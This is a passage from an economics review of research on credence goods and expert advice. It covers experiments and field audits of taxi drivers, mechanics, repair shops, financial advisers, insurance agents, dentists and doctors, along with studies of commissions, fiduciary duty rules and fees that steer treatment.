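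These feelings explain why mechanics sometimes behaved better than predicted and sometimes worse. With no protection, the theory predicts the worst treatment, so considerate mechanics can only do better than predicted, and 27% of them gave the right repair in every round. With verifiability and equal profits, the theory predicts perfect treatment, which resentful mechanics can only worsen. Under liability, a mechanic who wants to take more from her customer can overcharge him without doing an unnecessary large repair, which would cost her 4 more and take nothing extra from him.

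Competition lowered prices by about 2 but did not make mechanics more honest overall. Letting drivers recognise mechanics they had dealt with before also did little. When the computer matched drivers with mechanics and there was no other protection, recognition raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%, and drivers gained nothing from trading more. Part of the difficulty is that a driver with a small fault gets a working car even from a mechanic who only does small repairs, so a good experience is weak evidence that the mechanic is honest.

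*Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 576 students in which experts' diagnoses could be wrong. A minor problem needed a service that cost the expert 20, and a major problem, which 40% of customers had, needed one that cost 60. Customers could see which service they received. An expert who gave the cheaper service to a customer with a major problem had to pay the customer 50.

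Experts followed the diagnosis 77% of the time when it was always right, and 70% of the time when it was correct in only 70% of cases. Full insurance, under which customers paid a fixed premium instead of the price of the service, reduced the rate from 76% to 72%. But insured customers traded more often, and insurance increased the total gains from trade.

Some experts could choose how accurate a diagnosis to buy. A perfect diagnosis cost 10 and would have saved an average of 24 compared with giving everyone the expensive service. Experts bought it only 14% of the time, and in 18% of cases they bought no information. They spent less on diagnosis when customers were insured. In this experiment, experts were most likely to follow the diagnosis when the cheap service was more profitable than the expensive one, because having to pay for failures deterred them from undertreating and the prices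 gave them no reason to overtreat. The best prices therefore depend on what other protection the customer has.

### How far the results apply to real experts

Because experimenters can change one rule at a time, Dulleck and colleagues could show that liability, and not some other difference between markets, raised trade. Their experiment is a less reliable guide to how large each problem is outside the laboratory. Undertreatment was common in the experiment and overtreatment rare, whereas overtreatment appears to be the larger problem in medicine. Medicine has several features that the experiment lacked. Dulleck and colleagues point out that doctors often can't set their own prices, that regulated prices may favour the more expensive treatment, and that insured patients have less reason to worry about the cost. A doctor who is unsure of her diagnosis and fears a lawsuit also has a reason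 to overtreat.

Beck and colleagues ran a similar experiment with professional car mechanics, who were significantly more likely than other participants to provide unnecessary services. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, who describe the study, suggest that the mechanics may have been following habits from their training. Experiments with students could therefore underestimate overtreatment. But a professional may have a licence and a reputation to lose, whereas the students in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment dealt with one another anonymously and earned about 14 euros on average.

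The gap in knowledge is also much smaller in most of these experiments than in real consultations. A principal in Cai and Wang's game lacked one number, which he would have understood perfectly if he had seen it. He knew every possible state, the expert's exact bias and the payoff from each action, and after each round he found out whether she had misled him, whereas a patient may never find out. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation had large effects in a market where customers always discovered when they had received poor quality. Dulleck and colleagues think their own results were weaker because customers could not always tell.

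## Field audits with trained customers

Researchers who watch real experts at work can seldom tell what each customer needed. Field audits, also called mystery-shopper studies, avoid this problem by using trained customers. Researchers choose a need for which they know the right answer, such as the shortest route to a hotel. The customers present it from a script to experts who don't know they are being studied, and the researchers compare what the experts do with the right answer. They usually also vary one detail of the script, such as whether the customer seems to know the trade.

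Varying the script helps to separate dishonesty from incompetence. Suppose mechanics recommend a needless repair to 60% of customers who seem ignorant and to 50% of those who seem knowledgeable. If researchers assigned the scripts to mechanics at random, the two groups of mechanics are equally skilled on average, so a lack of skill can't explain the gap of 10 percentage points. The 50% rate among customers who seem knowledgeable could come from mistakes, excessive caution, or dishonesty towards everybody. An audit can therefore show that experts exploit ignorance even when it can't show how much of their bad advice is dishonest.

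### Taxi drivers and what the passenger knows

Taxi rides suit this method well because drivers rarely misunderstand what a passenger needs, and an unnecessary detour has no value to the passenger. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) studied taxis in Athens. Five researchers posing as passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes (Balafoutas, 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*). They worked in groups of three, with each person taking a separate taxi from the same place to the same destination.

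One passenger named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The second, also in Greek, asked whether the driver knew the place and said he was not familiar with the city. The third said the same in English. Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a driver could expect a Greek from another town, but not a foreigner, to know them.

| Passenger's role | Probably knows the route | Probably knows the fare rules | Detours | Share of passengers overcharged |
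|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | Yes | Short and rare | About 5% |
| Greek from elsewhere | No | Yes | About twice as long | About 5% |
| Foreigner | No | No | About twice as long | About 20% |

Drivers exploited whatever passengers did not know about the route or the fare. They took strangers to the city, foreign or not, on longer detours than locals, but only foreigners faced a much higher risk of an inflated bill. Drivers who were just bad at navigating would have taken locals on equally long detours, and honest mistakes about the fare would not have been so concentrated among passengers who spoke English.

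An earlier draft, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), also titled *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, covers 174 rides and explains how the researchers measured cheating. Each passenger carried a hidden satellite logger that recorded the taxi's position every second, which let the researchers calculate the length of any detour and the correct fare. The three passengers set off one or two minutes apart, so they faced similar traffic.

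Drivers either owned their taxis or leased them for a fixed sum per shift, so they kept all the extra money they made by cheating. The researchers estimated that a minute spent on a detour earned a driver about €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute in a traffic jam. The harm to most passengers was small, though. The average ride was 12.9 kilometres long and included about 1 unnecessary kilometre, which added €0.66 to a fare of roughly €10. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in the full study, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged.

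The researchers also varied how rich the passengers looked. Some wore a suit, carried a briefcase and, where possible, asked for an expensive hotel, while others wore casual clothes, carried a backpack and asked for a cheap hostel nearby. In the draft, richer-looking passengers seemed to suffer more fraud, but in the published study, which had twice as many rides, Balafoutas and colleagues concluded that perceived income seemed to have no effect. The effect of ignorance remained in the larger sample.

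### When somebody else pays the bill

An insured customer has less reason to keep costs down, and a seller who expects this may raise the bill without being asked. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-degree moral hazard in a real-world credence goods market*, call this response second-degree moral hazard. Researchers can't easily distinguish it from ordinary moral hazard in insurance records, where the customer asks for more, because both raise spending. In an audit, they control what the customer asks for, so only the seller's response can raise the bill.

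The researchers returned to the Athens taxis to test this. Every passenger told the driver that he or she was not from the city and, shortly after setting off, asked for a receipt. Half added that they needed it to claim the fare back from their employer. Because everyone asked for a receipt, the request could not explain any difference between the two groups. The researchers counted a passenger as overcharged if the excess was at least 5% of the total price.

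*Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (LSE Business Review, 2017) summarises the final study, which covered 400 rides. Drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20% of those who did not. Fares were 6.7% higher on average for passengers who mentioned an employer. If the additional cases of overcharging account for the whole increase, each added about 40% to the fare. That is plausible, because drivers could overcharge by applying the night rate during the day, and the night rate was 75% higher per kilometre.

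Mentioning an employer did not lead to longer detours. A likely reason is that a detour still wastes the passenger's time, whereas only the employer pays for an inflated bill. Drivers may have expected passengers to object to a detour but not to overcharging.

Even when passengers did not mention an employer, drivers overcharged 20% of them. In the earlier study, which used almost the same opening script, drivers overcharged about 5% of Greek-speaking strangers. The overall rate of cheating can evidently differ a good deal between two audits of the same trade in the same city. The difference between two scripts used on the same route within a few minutes is more reliable.

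Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) tested the same idea on computer repair shops in Austria. Telling a shop that insurance would cover the repair raised the average bill by more than 80%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that most of the fraud was overcharging for working time, and some was replacing parts unnecessarily. Caution does not explain charging for hours nobody worked, though it might make a repairer more willing to replace a doubtful part when the owner doesn't have to pay for it. A later study of German repair shops produced similar evidence.

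In both trades, experts treated customers with the same need differently depending on who was paying. Comparing prices and refusing bad offers protect buyers less when they have no reason to do either and the insurer or employer who pays does not see the work.

### Repairs and the possibility of honest mistakes

Mechanics, unlike taxi drivers, often have to solve a difficult problem before they can do the job. Schneider (2012) took a test car to garages undercover and found that more than half of their repairs were unnecessary. The garages also often failed to fix the car's actual faults. Greed can't easily explain these failures, since a garage that overlooks a fault loses the chance to charge for repairing it. Balafoutas and colleagues note that Schneider acknowledged incompetence might have contributed to both kinds of error. Careful mechanics might also replace a part early to prevent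 a breakdown.

Schneider varied whether the customer seemed likely to return. A garage that wants repeat business has more to lose from cheating a customer who might come back, but customers who presented themselves as possible regulars did not receive significantly better service. This could be because most errors were honest, since the prospect of future business doesn't make a mechanic more skilful, or because mechanics thought customers would never discover the errors. The experiment therefore casts doubt on reputation as a remedy but doesn't establish why the service was poor.

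Germany's national motoring club regularly sends test cars to garages, and Rasch and Waibel used the results to study overcharging. Competent garages and those facing more competition had less incentive to overcharge, while garages in financial difficulty and those that cared little about their reputation had more. The study did not assign these characteristics at random, so it is weaker evidence about causes than an audit that varies what the customers say. Still, the findings suggest that skill and honesty can go together, perhaps because a garage that repairs cars well can make a living without inflating its bills.

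Balafoutas suggests that customers protect themselves by appearing knowledgeable, for example by learning some technical terms before going to a garage, or mentioning a fictitious doctor in the family before agreeing to medical treatment. A later experiment gives reason for caution. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had customers take computers with the same minor fault to repair shops. Some customers said nothing about the cause, and others offered a diagnosis they said they had found online. In *Why Customers Who 'Already Know What's Wrong' Pay More*, an article for repair businesses, Resnick reports that offering a diagnosis did not save customers money, and that those who offered a wrong one paid far more.

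When a customer offers a wrong diagnosis, the shop learns that he can't judge the repair and may also learn what he is prepared to believe. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hyndman and Ozerturk in which a little information can make customers easier to cheat. The customers arrive with some idea of how serious their problem is, and the expert can see what they think. Among those who would pay for an expensive repair, the expert most often cheats the ones who already suspect a major problem, because they are readiest to accept that diagnosis.

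Some precautions don't require the customer to make a diagnosis. Balafoutas recommends following a taxi's route on a phone, and asking a mechanic to put the replaced parts in the boot. With the phone, the customer can at least see the right route. The old parts show only that the mechanic replaced something, so they protect against a bill for work that wasn't done but not an unnecessary repair.

### Financial advisers and clients' mistakes

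Clients who visit a financial adviser often already have some savings and may be managing them badly. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested whether advisers correct such mistakes. They trained people to visit advisers with different portfolios, chosen so that the adviser would sometimes benefit from leaving the client's approach alone and sometimes from changing it.

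Some clients chased returns by moving their money into whatever had recently done well. This habit is usually bad for the client but benefits an adviser who earns money when clients trade. Others held a large amount of stock in a single company, which is risky and earns the adviser little. A third group held a well-diversified portfolio of index funds, which follow the whole market and charge very low fees. These clients had made no mistake, but an adviser could earn more by persuading them to move their money.

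Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for the adviser. The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. Even when clients already had diversified, low-fee portfolios, the advisers recommended actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments.

Random incompetence would not produce this pattern, because some of the errors would have reduced the advisers' income. But the visits can't show whether the advisers knew their advice was poor, though the client pays higher fees either way. An adviser who sincerely believes that a good manager can beat the market would also tell a client to leave an index fund. Years of working for commission might foster that belief, as knowing about a commission in advance seemed to do in the laboratory.

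### Life-insurance agents in India

About 90% of life insurance customers in India buy through an agent. Agents earned $3.73 billion in commissions in 2007–08, about 8.5% of premiums. These figures are from *Role of Financial Intermediaries in the Indian Life Insurance Sector* (Agarwal, 2011), which summarises a set of audits in Gujarat. The full study is *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017).

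The researchers trained people to visit agents and ask for a life insurance recommendation. The first experiment consisted of 299 visits. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines lifelong cover with saving. In this market, a customer could do better by buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in a savings account. But whole life policies paid agents much higher commissions, and agents overwhelmingly recommended them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that agents recommended suitable products as little as 5% of the time.

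When customers showed that they understood insurance well, agents were 14 percentage points less likely to recommend whole life. So at least some agents could recommend something better but did so only for customers who seemed to know the difference. The effect is modest given how common the bad advice was, and knowledgeable customers still had a good chance of getting it.

In another experiment, the researchers varied what customers needed and what they said they wanted, so that some asked for a product that did not suit them. Agarwal reports that agents gave equal weight to the need and the stated preference. They went along with mistaken preferences even when the suitable product would have paid them more. Differences in commission can't explain this, but the fear of losing a sale can, because an agent who contradicts a customer may earn nothing.

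An agent who wants above all to make a sale, unlike an expert with a fixed bias, leans towards whatever the customer already believes, so her advice will be least useful to the customers who most need correcting. This tendency also makes the result about knowledgeable customers harder to interpret, because some agents may have recommended a better product just to agree with them.

On 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy, which combines life insurance with investment in shares. Anagol and colleagues also found that after this change, agents recommended these policies substantially less often but turned to other products that paid high commissions and had no disclosure requirement.

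The new rule did not change what agents knew about insurance, so ignorance alone can't explain why their recommendations changed. The researchers did not control when the rule took effect, and other events in the market that summer could have contributed. Still, the change fits the view that agents wanted to keep their commissions without revealing them. Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, these agents could avoid disclosure by selling a different product. Agarwal therefore recommends applying the same disclosure rules to all products that customers might buy instead.

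Dishonesty probably explains only part of the poor advice. A follow-up survey of agents suggested that commissions and limited product knowledge both contributed. These two causes may reinforce each other, because an agent who earns little from term insurance has little reason to learn about it.

### Dentists and doctors

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended some. Given the sample size, the true rate among similar dentists is probably between about 21% and 34%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, who describe the study, report that dentists recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often when the patient appeared to have a low social and economic status.

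The study classifies all 50 recommendations as fraudulent, but some dentists may have misread an X-ray or preferred to treat a doubtful spot early. The effect of status is harder to attribute to error, because every dentist examined the same teeth. If dentists had mainly been looking for patients who could afford more treatment, they would have overtreated the richer-looking patient more often. They may instead have assumed that a poorer patient knew less about dentistry or was less likely to seek a second opinion. More innocently, they may have doubted that such a patient would return for regular check-ups and so preferred to treat the teeth immediately.

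*Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2014) used trained patients to test the role of pay more directly. Chinese hospitals earned money from the drugs they sold, and doctors often prescribed antibiotics to people who didn't need them. The researchers sent patients with the same mild symptoms to different doctors, and had some of them ask for antibiotics but say that they would buy the drugs elsewhere. This removed the hospital's profit from the sale without changing the illness, and doctors prescribed antibiotics much less often. Medical ignorance can't explain the drop, since doctors knew as much about antibiotics whichever pharmacy sold them. The researchers concluded that the overuse came largely from doctors' incentives and not from patients' demands.

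### What audits can't measure

Most audits consist of a single visit by a stranger. This resembles a taxi ride in a foreign city more than a patient's visits to the same doctor over many years. A long relationship may restrain an expert who values the client's loyalty, but it may also give her a chance to exploit the client that an audit would miss. For example, an expert like Sobel's enemy, who gives good advice until the stakes are high, would pass a single-visit audit.

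Researchers also choose simple needs, because they must be sure that a recommendation is wrong. Complicated cases leave experts more room for both honest disagreement and self-interest, and audits provide little evidence about which matters more. Medical audits find overtreatment more easily than undertreatment, because researchers can send a healthy person to a dentist and count unnecessary fillings, but they can't give someone a serious illness to see whether doctors detect it. Car repair audits avoid this problem because researchers can break a car on purpose.

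An audit records advice, which a real client may not follow. The trained customers who visited Indian insurance agents did not intend to buy a policy, so the visits can't show whether a real customer would have asked a relative first or decided to buy nothing. Trained customers also have to follow a script, so they can't bargain, complain or walk away as a real customer might.

The method depends above all on somebody knowing the right answer. In Athens, researchers got it from a satellite logger and the official fare rules. If nobody outside the profession can judge the advice, researchers can still send two customers with the same need and see whether the one who seems ignorant or insured gets a different recommendation. If so, something other than the need influenced the expert, but researchers can't tell which customer got the better advice or whether both got bad advice.

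## Market records of financial and insurance advisers

Audits can't measure what bad advice costs real clients, and the sums could be large. Financial advisers in the United States manage over $30 trillion and plan the finances of roughly half of households, according to *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019). Sales records show what clients bought and what they paid, but not what they needed. Researchers therefore try to separate the adviser's influence from the client's wishes by comparing clients' purchases with, for example, what advisers buy for themselves or what clients buy under different rules.

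### Misconduct and its consequences

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of US financial advisers had misconduct records, and that the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders. In a 2016 version of the paper, which covers 2005 to 2015, they report that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

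In Sobel's model, an investor who catches his adviser misleading him never listens to her again. Employers are more forgiving, and about half of advisers keep their jobs after misconduct. Of those who lose their jobs, 44% find new work in financial services, so about 72% of offenders stay in the industry. Firms with persistent misconduct survive alongside firms with clean records, which could happen if many clients never look up an adviser's past.

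These figures cover the number of advisers, not the amount of money involved, and include only reported misconduct. The high rate of reoffending suggests that the records reflect more than bad luck, although advisers who sell riskier products might also attract repeated complaints. An adviser can keep a clean record for her whole career while recommending a legal but overpriced fund to every client.

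### Commissions and steering

A variable annuity is a retirement product whose value depends on the investments inside it. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive ones. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) estimates that sales are four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. An insurer that wants to sell more annuities therefore has a much stronger reason to please the broker than the buyer. This ratio measures influence on sales, not investors' losses. Some expensive annuities may include guarantees that buyers want, so a high commission alone doesn't prove that a sale was bad.

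Several studies have found that mutual fund investors who buy through brokers or advisers do worse than those who choose for themselves. This is weak evidence about the advice, because people who seek advice may differ from people who don't. The US Council of Economic Advisers nevertheless concluded in 2015 that eliminating conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2018), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero cite both the studies and the estimate, and argue that ending conflicts of interest would achieve less than policymakers hope.

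*The cost of steering in financial markets* (Guiso, Pozzi and colleagues, 2022) used data on all Italian mortgages to study how banks steer borrowers towards fixed or adjustable interest rates, depending on which suits the bank. An earlier version (2019) mentions advice and advertising among the ways banks do this. In the model, sophisticated households know which type of loan is best for them, while naive ones can be steered. The average cost of this steering is equivalent to 16% of the annual mortgage payment.

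Guiso and colleagues conclude that restricting steering might leave households substantially worse off, because steering also conveys information about mortgages. Similarly, the principal in Crawford and Sobel's model loses from his expert's bias but would often lose more without her advice. A financial literacy campaign would help naive households but hurt sophisticated ones. Sophisticated investors in Ottaviani's model likewise benefit from the presence of naive investors.

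Nobody can directly observe which households are naive, so the accuracy of the 16% figure depends on how well the model identifies them from the mortgages they chose. If some borrowers picked a loan for reasons the model leaves out, their choices could be wrongly attributed to steering.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

High fees and poor returns look the same whether an adviser is selfish or mistaken. To tell the two apart, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined how advisers invested their own money. Two Canadian firms supplied data from 1999 to 2013 on more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no fiduciary (legal) duty to serve the client's interest. About three-quarters of them kept a personal portfolio at their firm, which clients could see only if the adviser chose to show them.

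The 2018 version gives the following averages.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in index funds and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Annual charges of funds held | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Past-year performance of funds bought (percentile) | 60th | 63rd |
| Turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Extra risk from poor diversification (annual volatility) | 7.3% | 8.1% |

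Advisers made the same mistakes as their clients, to a slightly greater degree. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than a passive investment with similar risk. Before fees, neither group did detectably worse than the market, so fees account for most of the shortfall.

Advisers influence what their clients buy. To separate this influence from clients' tendency to choose advisers who share their tastes, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or left the industry. Most of these clients moved as a group to the same new adviser, so few were choosing someone to match their own views. Fixed differences between clients explained about 31% of the variation in the fees they paid, and taking account of who advised them raised this to 48%. Advisers who bought investments that had recently done well for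 themselves also tended to have clients who did the same.

Advisers who left the industry continued to chase returns and buy expensive, actively managed funds, even though they no longer had clients to persuade. This suggests they had not held such funds only to convince clients that the funds were good. Advisers also invested most like their clients when their own portfolios were large, which is when pretending would have cost them most.

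Advisers receive commissions on their own purchases, so an expensive fund costs them less than it costs a client. Their portfolios are therefore an imperfect guide to what they would choose if they weren't paid to sell. But the commissions covered only part of the charges, and the 3-point shortfall remains after counting them.

In the laboratory, advisers who knew about a commission in advance seemed to convince themselves to recommend the investment that paid it. The Canadian advisers' beliefs probably arose differently, because their trading did not change systematically from before they joined the industry to when they left. Commissions could still play a part, since someone who sincerely believes in expensive funds can earn a good living selling them and may stay in the industry longer than a sceptic would. Linnainmaa and colleagues say that firms with poor incentives could also hire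 advisers who will give "sincere, but expensive, advice", but they don't think these two firms did so, because the firms checked little beyond an adviser's licence. They also caution that conflicts of interest may matter more for other advisers and in other countries.

### Estate agents who know better

Estate agents behave differently when they sell their own homes. In *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2005) studied 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including roughly 3,300 sales of homes owned by agents. They found that the agents' homes sold for about 3.7% more than other homes and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

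Agents might hurry a client because of how they are paid. According to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, NBER's summary of the study, the seller usually pays a 6% commission, and the selling agent keeps 1.5% of the price after sharing with the buyer's agent and her own firm. Suppose a client has an offer of $300,000 and could get 3.7% more by waiting another ten days. The delay would bring him about $10,400 after commission, but would earn his agent only about $167 for ten more days of work. She is better off telling him that the offer is a good one, even though she would wait if the house were hers.

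Levitt and Syverson adjusted for many housing characteristics, but agents' own homes may be better in ways the records miss, or agents may be more patient sellers. Neither explanation easily accounts for their finding that the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients.

Linnainmaa and colleagues cite work by Bronnenberg and co-authors, who found that pharmacists and chefs buying for themselves are less likely than the public to choose national brands when a cheaper equivalent is available. The Canadian advisers showed no preference for cheaper products.

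The estate agent in the standard example knows the true state of the world but is biased. The sincere fund adviser wants for her client what she wants for herself, so she has no bias, but she is wrong about the state. Most of the theory assumes that the expert knows the state, so little of it applies to her. Her client would gain nothing from getting her to reveal more of her beliefs.

A client can improve an estate agent's advice by changing how she is paid. If she received 20% of everything above $300,000, waiting for the higher price would earn her $2,220 instead of $167. The client would have to set that threshold himself, because an agent who expected such a contract would have a reason to understate the house's value. Changing a sincere fund adviser's fee would do little for her clients, because she recommends expensive funds in the belief that they are better. Her clients need her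 to learn otherwise or need to stop letting her choose the funds.

Asking an expert "what would you do in my place?" also helps only against bias, not against mistakes the expert sincerely believes. A home seller would learn something useful if he could find out how long his agent would hold out for a better price on her own house. An investor who asked to see his adviser's portfolio would find the same expensive funds she had recommended to him, and might trust her more.

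A limit on the charges of products that advisers may recommend would restrain both selfish advisers and mistaken ones. It works like the cap in the theory of delegation, and also requires whoever sets it to know roughly how high is too high.

### What happens when advisers owe a duty to clients

US states differ in whether their common law imposes a fiduciary duty on financial advisers. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences to study sales of deferred annuities, in which a client pays an insurer now for income later. They found that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 growing at 4% a year, that would add about $10,800 over 20 years. The increase in returns is a quarter of what the Council of Economic Advisers expected from eliminating conflicted advice, though the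 two figures cover different products and a fiduciary duty doesn't eliminate commissions.

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. This could hurt or help clients, depending on why firms stayed away. If the duty mainly adds fixed costs, such as paperwork and legal advice, it deters honest and dishonest firms alike. But it could also deter mainly the firms that rely on poor advice, by making such advice more expensive to give because clients can sue. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that both effects matter. In their simulations, a stricter duty always improved the quality of advice.

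Comparing states is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison, but states that impose the duty may differ from the others in ways that also affect returns. The returns also cover only people who bought an annuity, so they leave out anyone who didn't buy one because they could no longer find an adviser.

Egan, Ge and Tang found that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% after the US Department of Labor proposed in 2016 to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard. Sales also became more sensitive to expenses. Brokers learned nothing new about annuities from the proposal, so the fall is hard to explain if they had been recommending expensive products only because they believed in them. Beliefs like those Linnainmaa and colleagues found among Canadian fund advisers therefore probably don't fully explain brokers' recommendations in the US annuity market. However, the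 threat of a lawsuit might also deter a broker who sincerely preferred the expensive product. The evidence also comes from a single proposal, and anything else that changed in the annuity market at the same time could have contributed to the fall.

A US appeals court overturned the federal rule in 2018. According to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks*, the Biden administration completed another rule in 2024, meant to cover advice on moving savings out of a workplace retirement plan. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect and later struck it down. On 18 March 2026, the US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from federal regulations, restored its previous test, and said it had no current plans for a replacement.

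That test dates from 1975. An adviser is a fiduciary only if she gives advice regularly, under a mutual agreement that it will be the primary basis for investment decisions and will reflect the plan's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*. A broker who meets a retiring worker once and recommends that he put his life savings into an annuity can therefore fall outside the test. She still has some obligations, because the ruling left in place the best-interest standards set by the Securities and Exchange Commission and by the states, as InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) notes. Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026) describes another fiduciary rule, which the Department of Labor proposed in November 2026. It concerns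 environmental and social funds in workplace plans rather than which advisers owe clients a duty.

### Banning commissions

Australia and Britain went further and banned commissions on investment advice, Australia under a reform of 2012 and Britain in 2013. Under a fiduciary duty, an adviser still has a reason to favour some products but can be punished for acting on it. A ban removes the reason, much as equal profits on both repairs do for a mechanic. The effects of a ban are harder to measure because it applies to a whole country at once. Researchers can compare sales before and after, but they have no neighbouring state under the old rules from which to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

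The main worry about bans is that some people will go without advice. The median client in the Canadian data had C$23,500 invested. At the average charge of 2.36%, he paid about C$555 a year, some of which went to his adviser, without ever receiving a bill. If he had to write a cheque for even half that, he might go without an adviser.

Whether this would hurt him depends on what he does next. Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and a client with an adviser gives up 3 of those points, as the Canadian clients did. If he leaves his adviser and buys an index fund, he gains nearly 3 points a year. If he bought shares only because somebody he trusted encouraged him to, and now moves everything into savings, he loses 2 points a year.

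A client who leaves his adviser might go on buying the same kinds of funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that the habits they found among advised clients, such as chasing returns, match those earlier research found among people who invest without an adviser.

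## Medical records of doctors with a stake in treatment

Medicine is a hard test for the theory of biased experts, because professional norms require doctors to put the patient first and a bad decision can be fatal. If money still influences treatment, it probably influences experts with weaker norms too. Patients also have trouble noticing such influence, because they can't see the result of the treatment they didn't get. A woman who has had a caesarean, for example, can't find out how a vaginal birth would have gone.

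Medical records, like sales records, give incomplete information about what people needed. Doctors who earn more from an operation may also see more patients who need it. The most useful studies therefore examine changes in doctors' pay that were unrelated to patients' health, or compare patients who differ in how much they know.

### Fees and caesarean births

Doctors may operate more often when an operation pays better or when their income falls. Gruber and Owings (1996) looked for the second effect in US births between 1970 and 1982, when falling fertility left obstetricians with fewer deliveries. A caesarean paid more than a vaginal birth, so obstetricians could recover some lost income by performing more caesareans. A 10% fall in fertility was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean.

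That effect is small, and mothers' own requests for caesareans may account for some of it. US fertility fell by another 10% between 1989 and 1996, but the caesarean rate also fell, by 13%. The growth of managed care, in which insurers removed much of the financial reward for operating, may explain this fall.

*Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity* (Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, 1998) studied how doctors respond to being paid more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. This extra payment was smaller under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, than under private insurance. Using data from 1988 to 1992, the paper found that larger extra payments led to more caesareans, and that the difference in extra payments could explain between half and three-quarters of the gap in caesarean rates between Medicaid and private patients.

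A later replication, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, attributes much of this result to trends that coincided with the fee changes. It concludes that paying $1,000 more for a caesarean raises the rate by only about one percentage point. The fee seems to influence some decisions by obstetricians, but they evidently don't behave like the self-interested mechanic in the theory of credence goods, who does the more profitable repair on every car.

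### When Medicare changed its fees

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, adjusts doctors' fees for local costs. In 1997 it merged the 210 areas it used for these adjustments into 89. This generally raised fees in rural areas and lowered them in urban ones, by a little under 2% on average, for reasons unrelated to patients' health. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) followed the effects in about 2,200 counties, using claims from 1993 to 2005 for a 5% sample of Medicare patients.

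A 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care. US budget forecasters had assumed the opposite, that doctors would make up for 30 to 50% of a fee cut by providing more services. Doctors treated the same number of patients but gave each one more intensive services, and the response was much stronger for some kinds of care than for others.

| Type of care | Approximate increase after a 2% rise in fees |
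|---|---|
| All care | 3% |
| Relatively elective procedures, such as cataract removal | 8% |
| Other types of care | 2%, often imprecise |
| All care for heart patients | 1.7% |
| Heart patients' office visits | 1.5% |
| Angioplasty (widening a blocked artery with a balloon) | 6% |

Elective procedures made up a third of all care but two-thirds of the response. Clemens and Gottlieb explain this with a model in which doctors value both their income and their patients' health. Once surgeons have repaired every broken hip, another hip repair would help nobody, so a higher fee has little effect. Cataract surgery offers moderate benefits to many people, and for some of them the decision is close enough that the fee can change it. The harm done by the urologist in the earlier example also came from the 30 close cases.

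Doctors can also increase their stake in a treatment by investing in equipment. An orthopaedic surgeon who buys a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner can perform each additional scan at almost no cost, so most of the fee is profit. Doctors other than radiologists performed 13% of MRI scans but accounted for most of the increase in scanning when fees rose, although these estimates are imprecise.

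More care is harmful only if patients would have been better off without it, or if it isn't worth its cost. Among roughly 800,000 patients with heart disease, a 1% rise in fees lowered the chance of dying within four years by about 0.06 percentage points. The true effect could be zero, or more than twice the estimate. Deaths fell among patients under 75 but not among older ones, and hospital admissions for heart attacks rose slightly. Medicare claims don't show whether patients felt better, so the extra care could have had benefits the study missed.

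### Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

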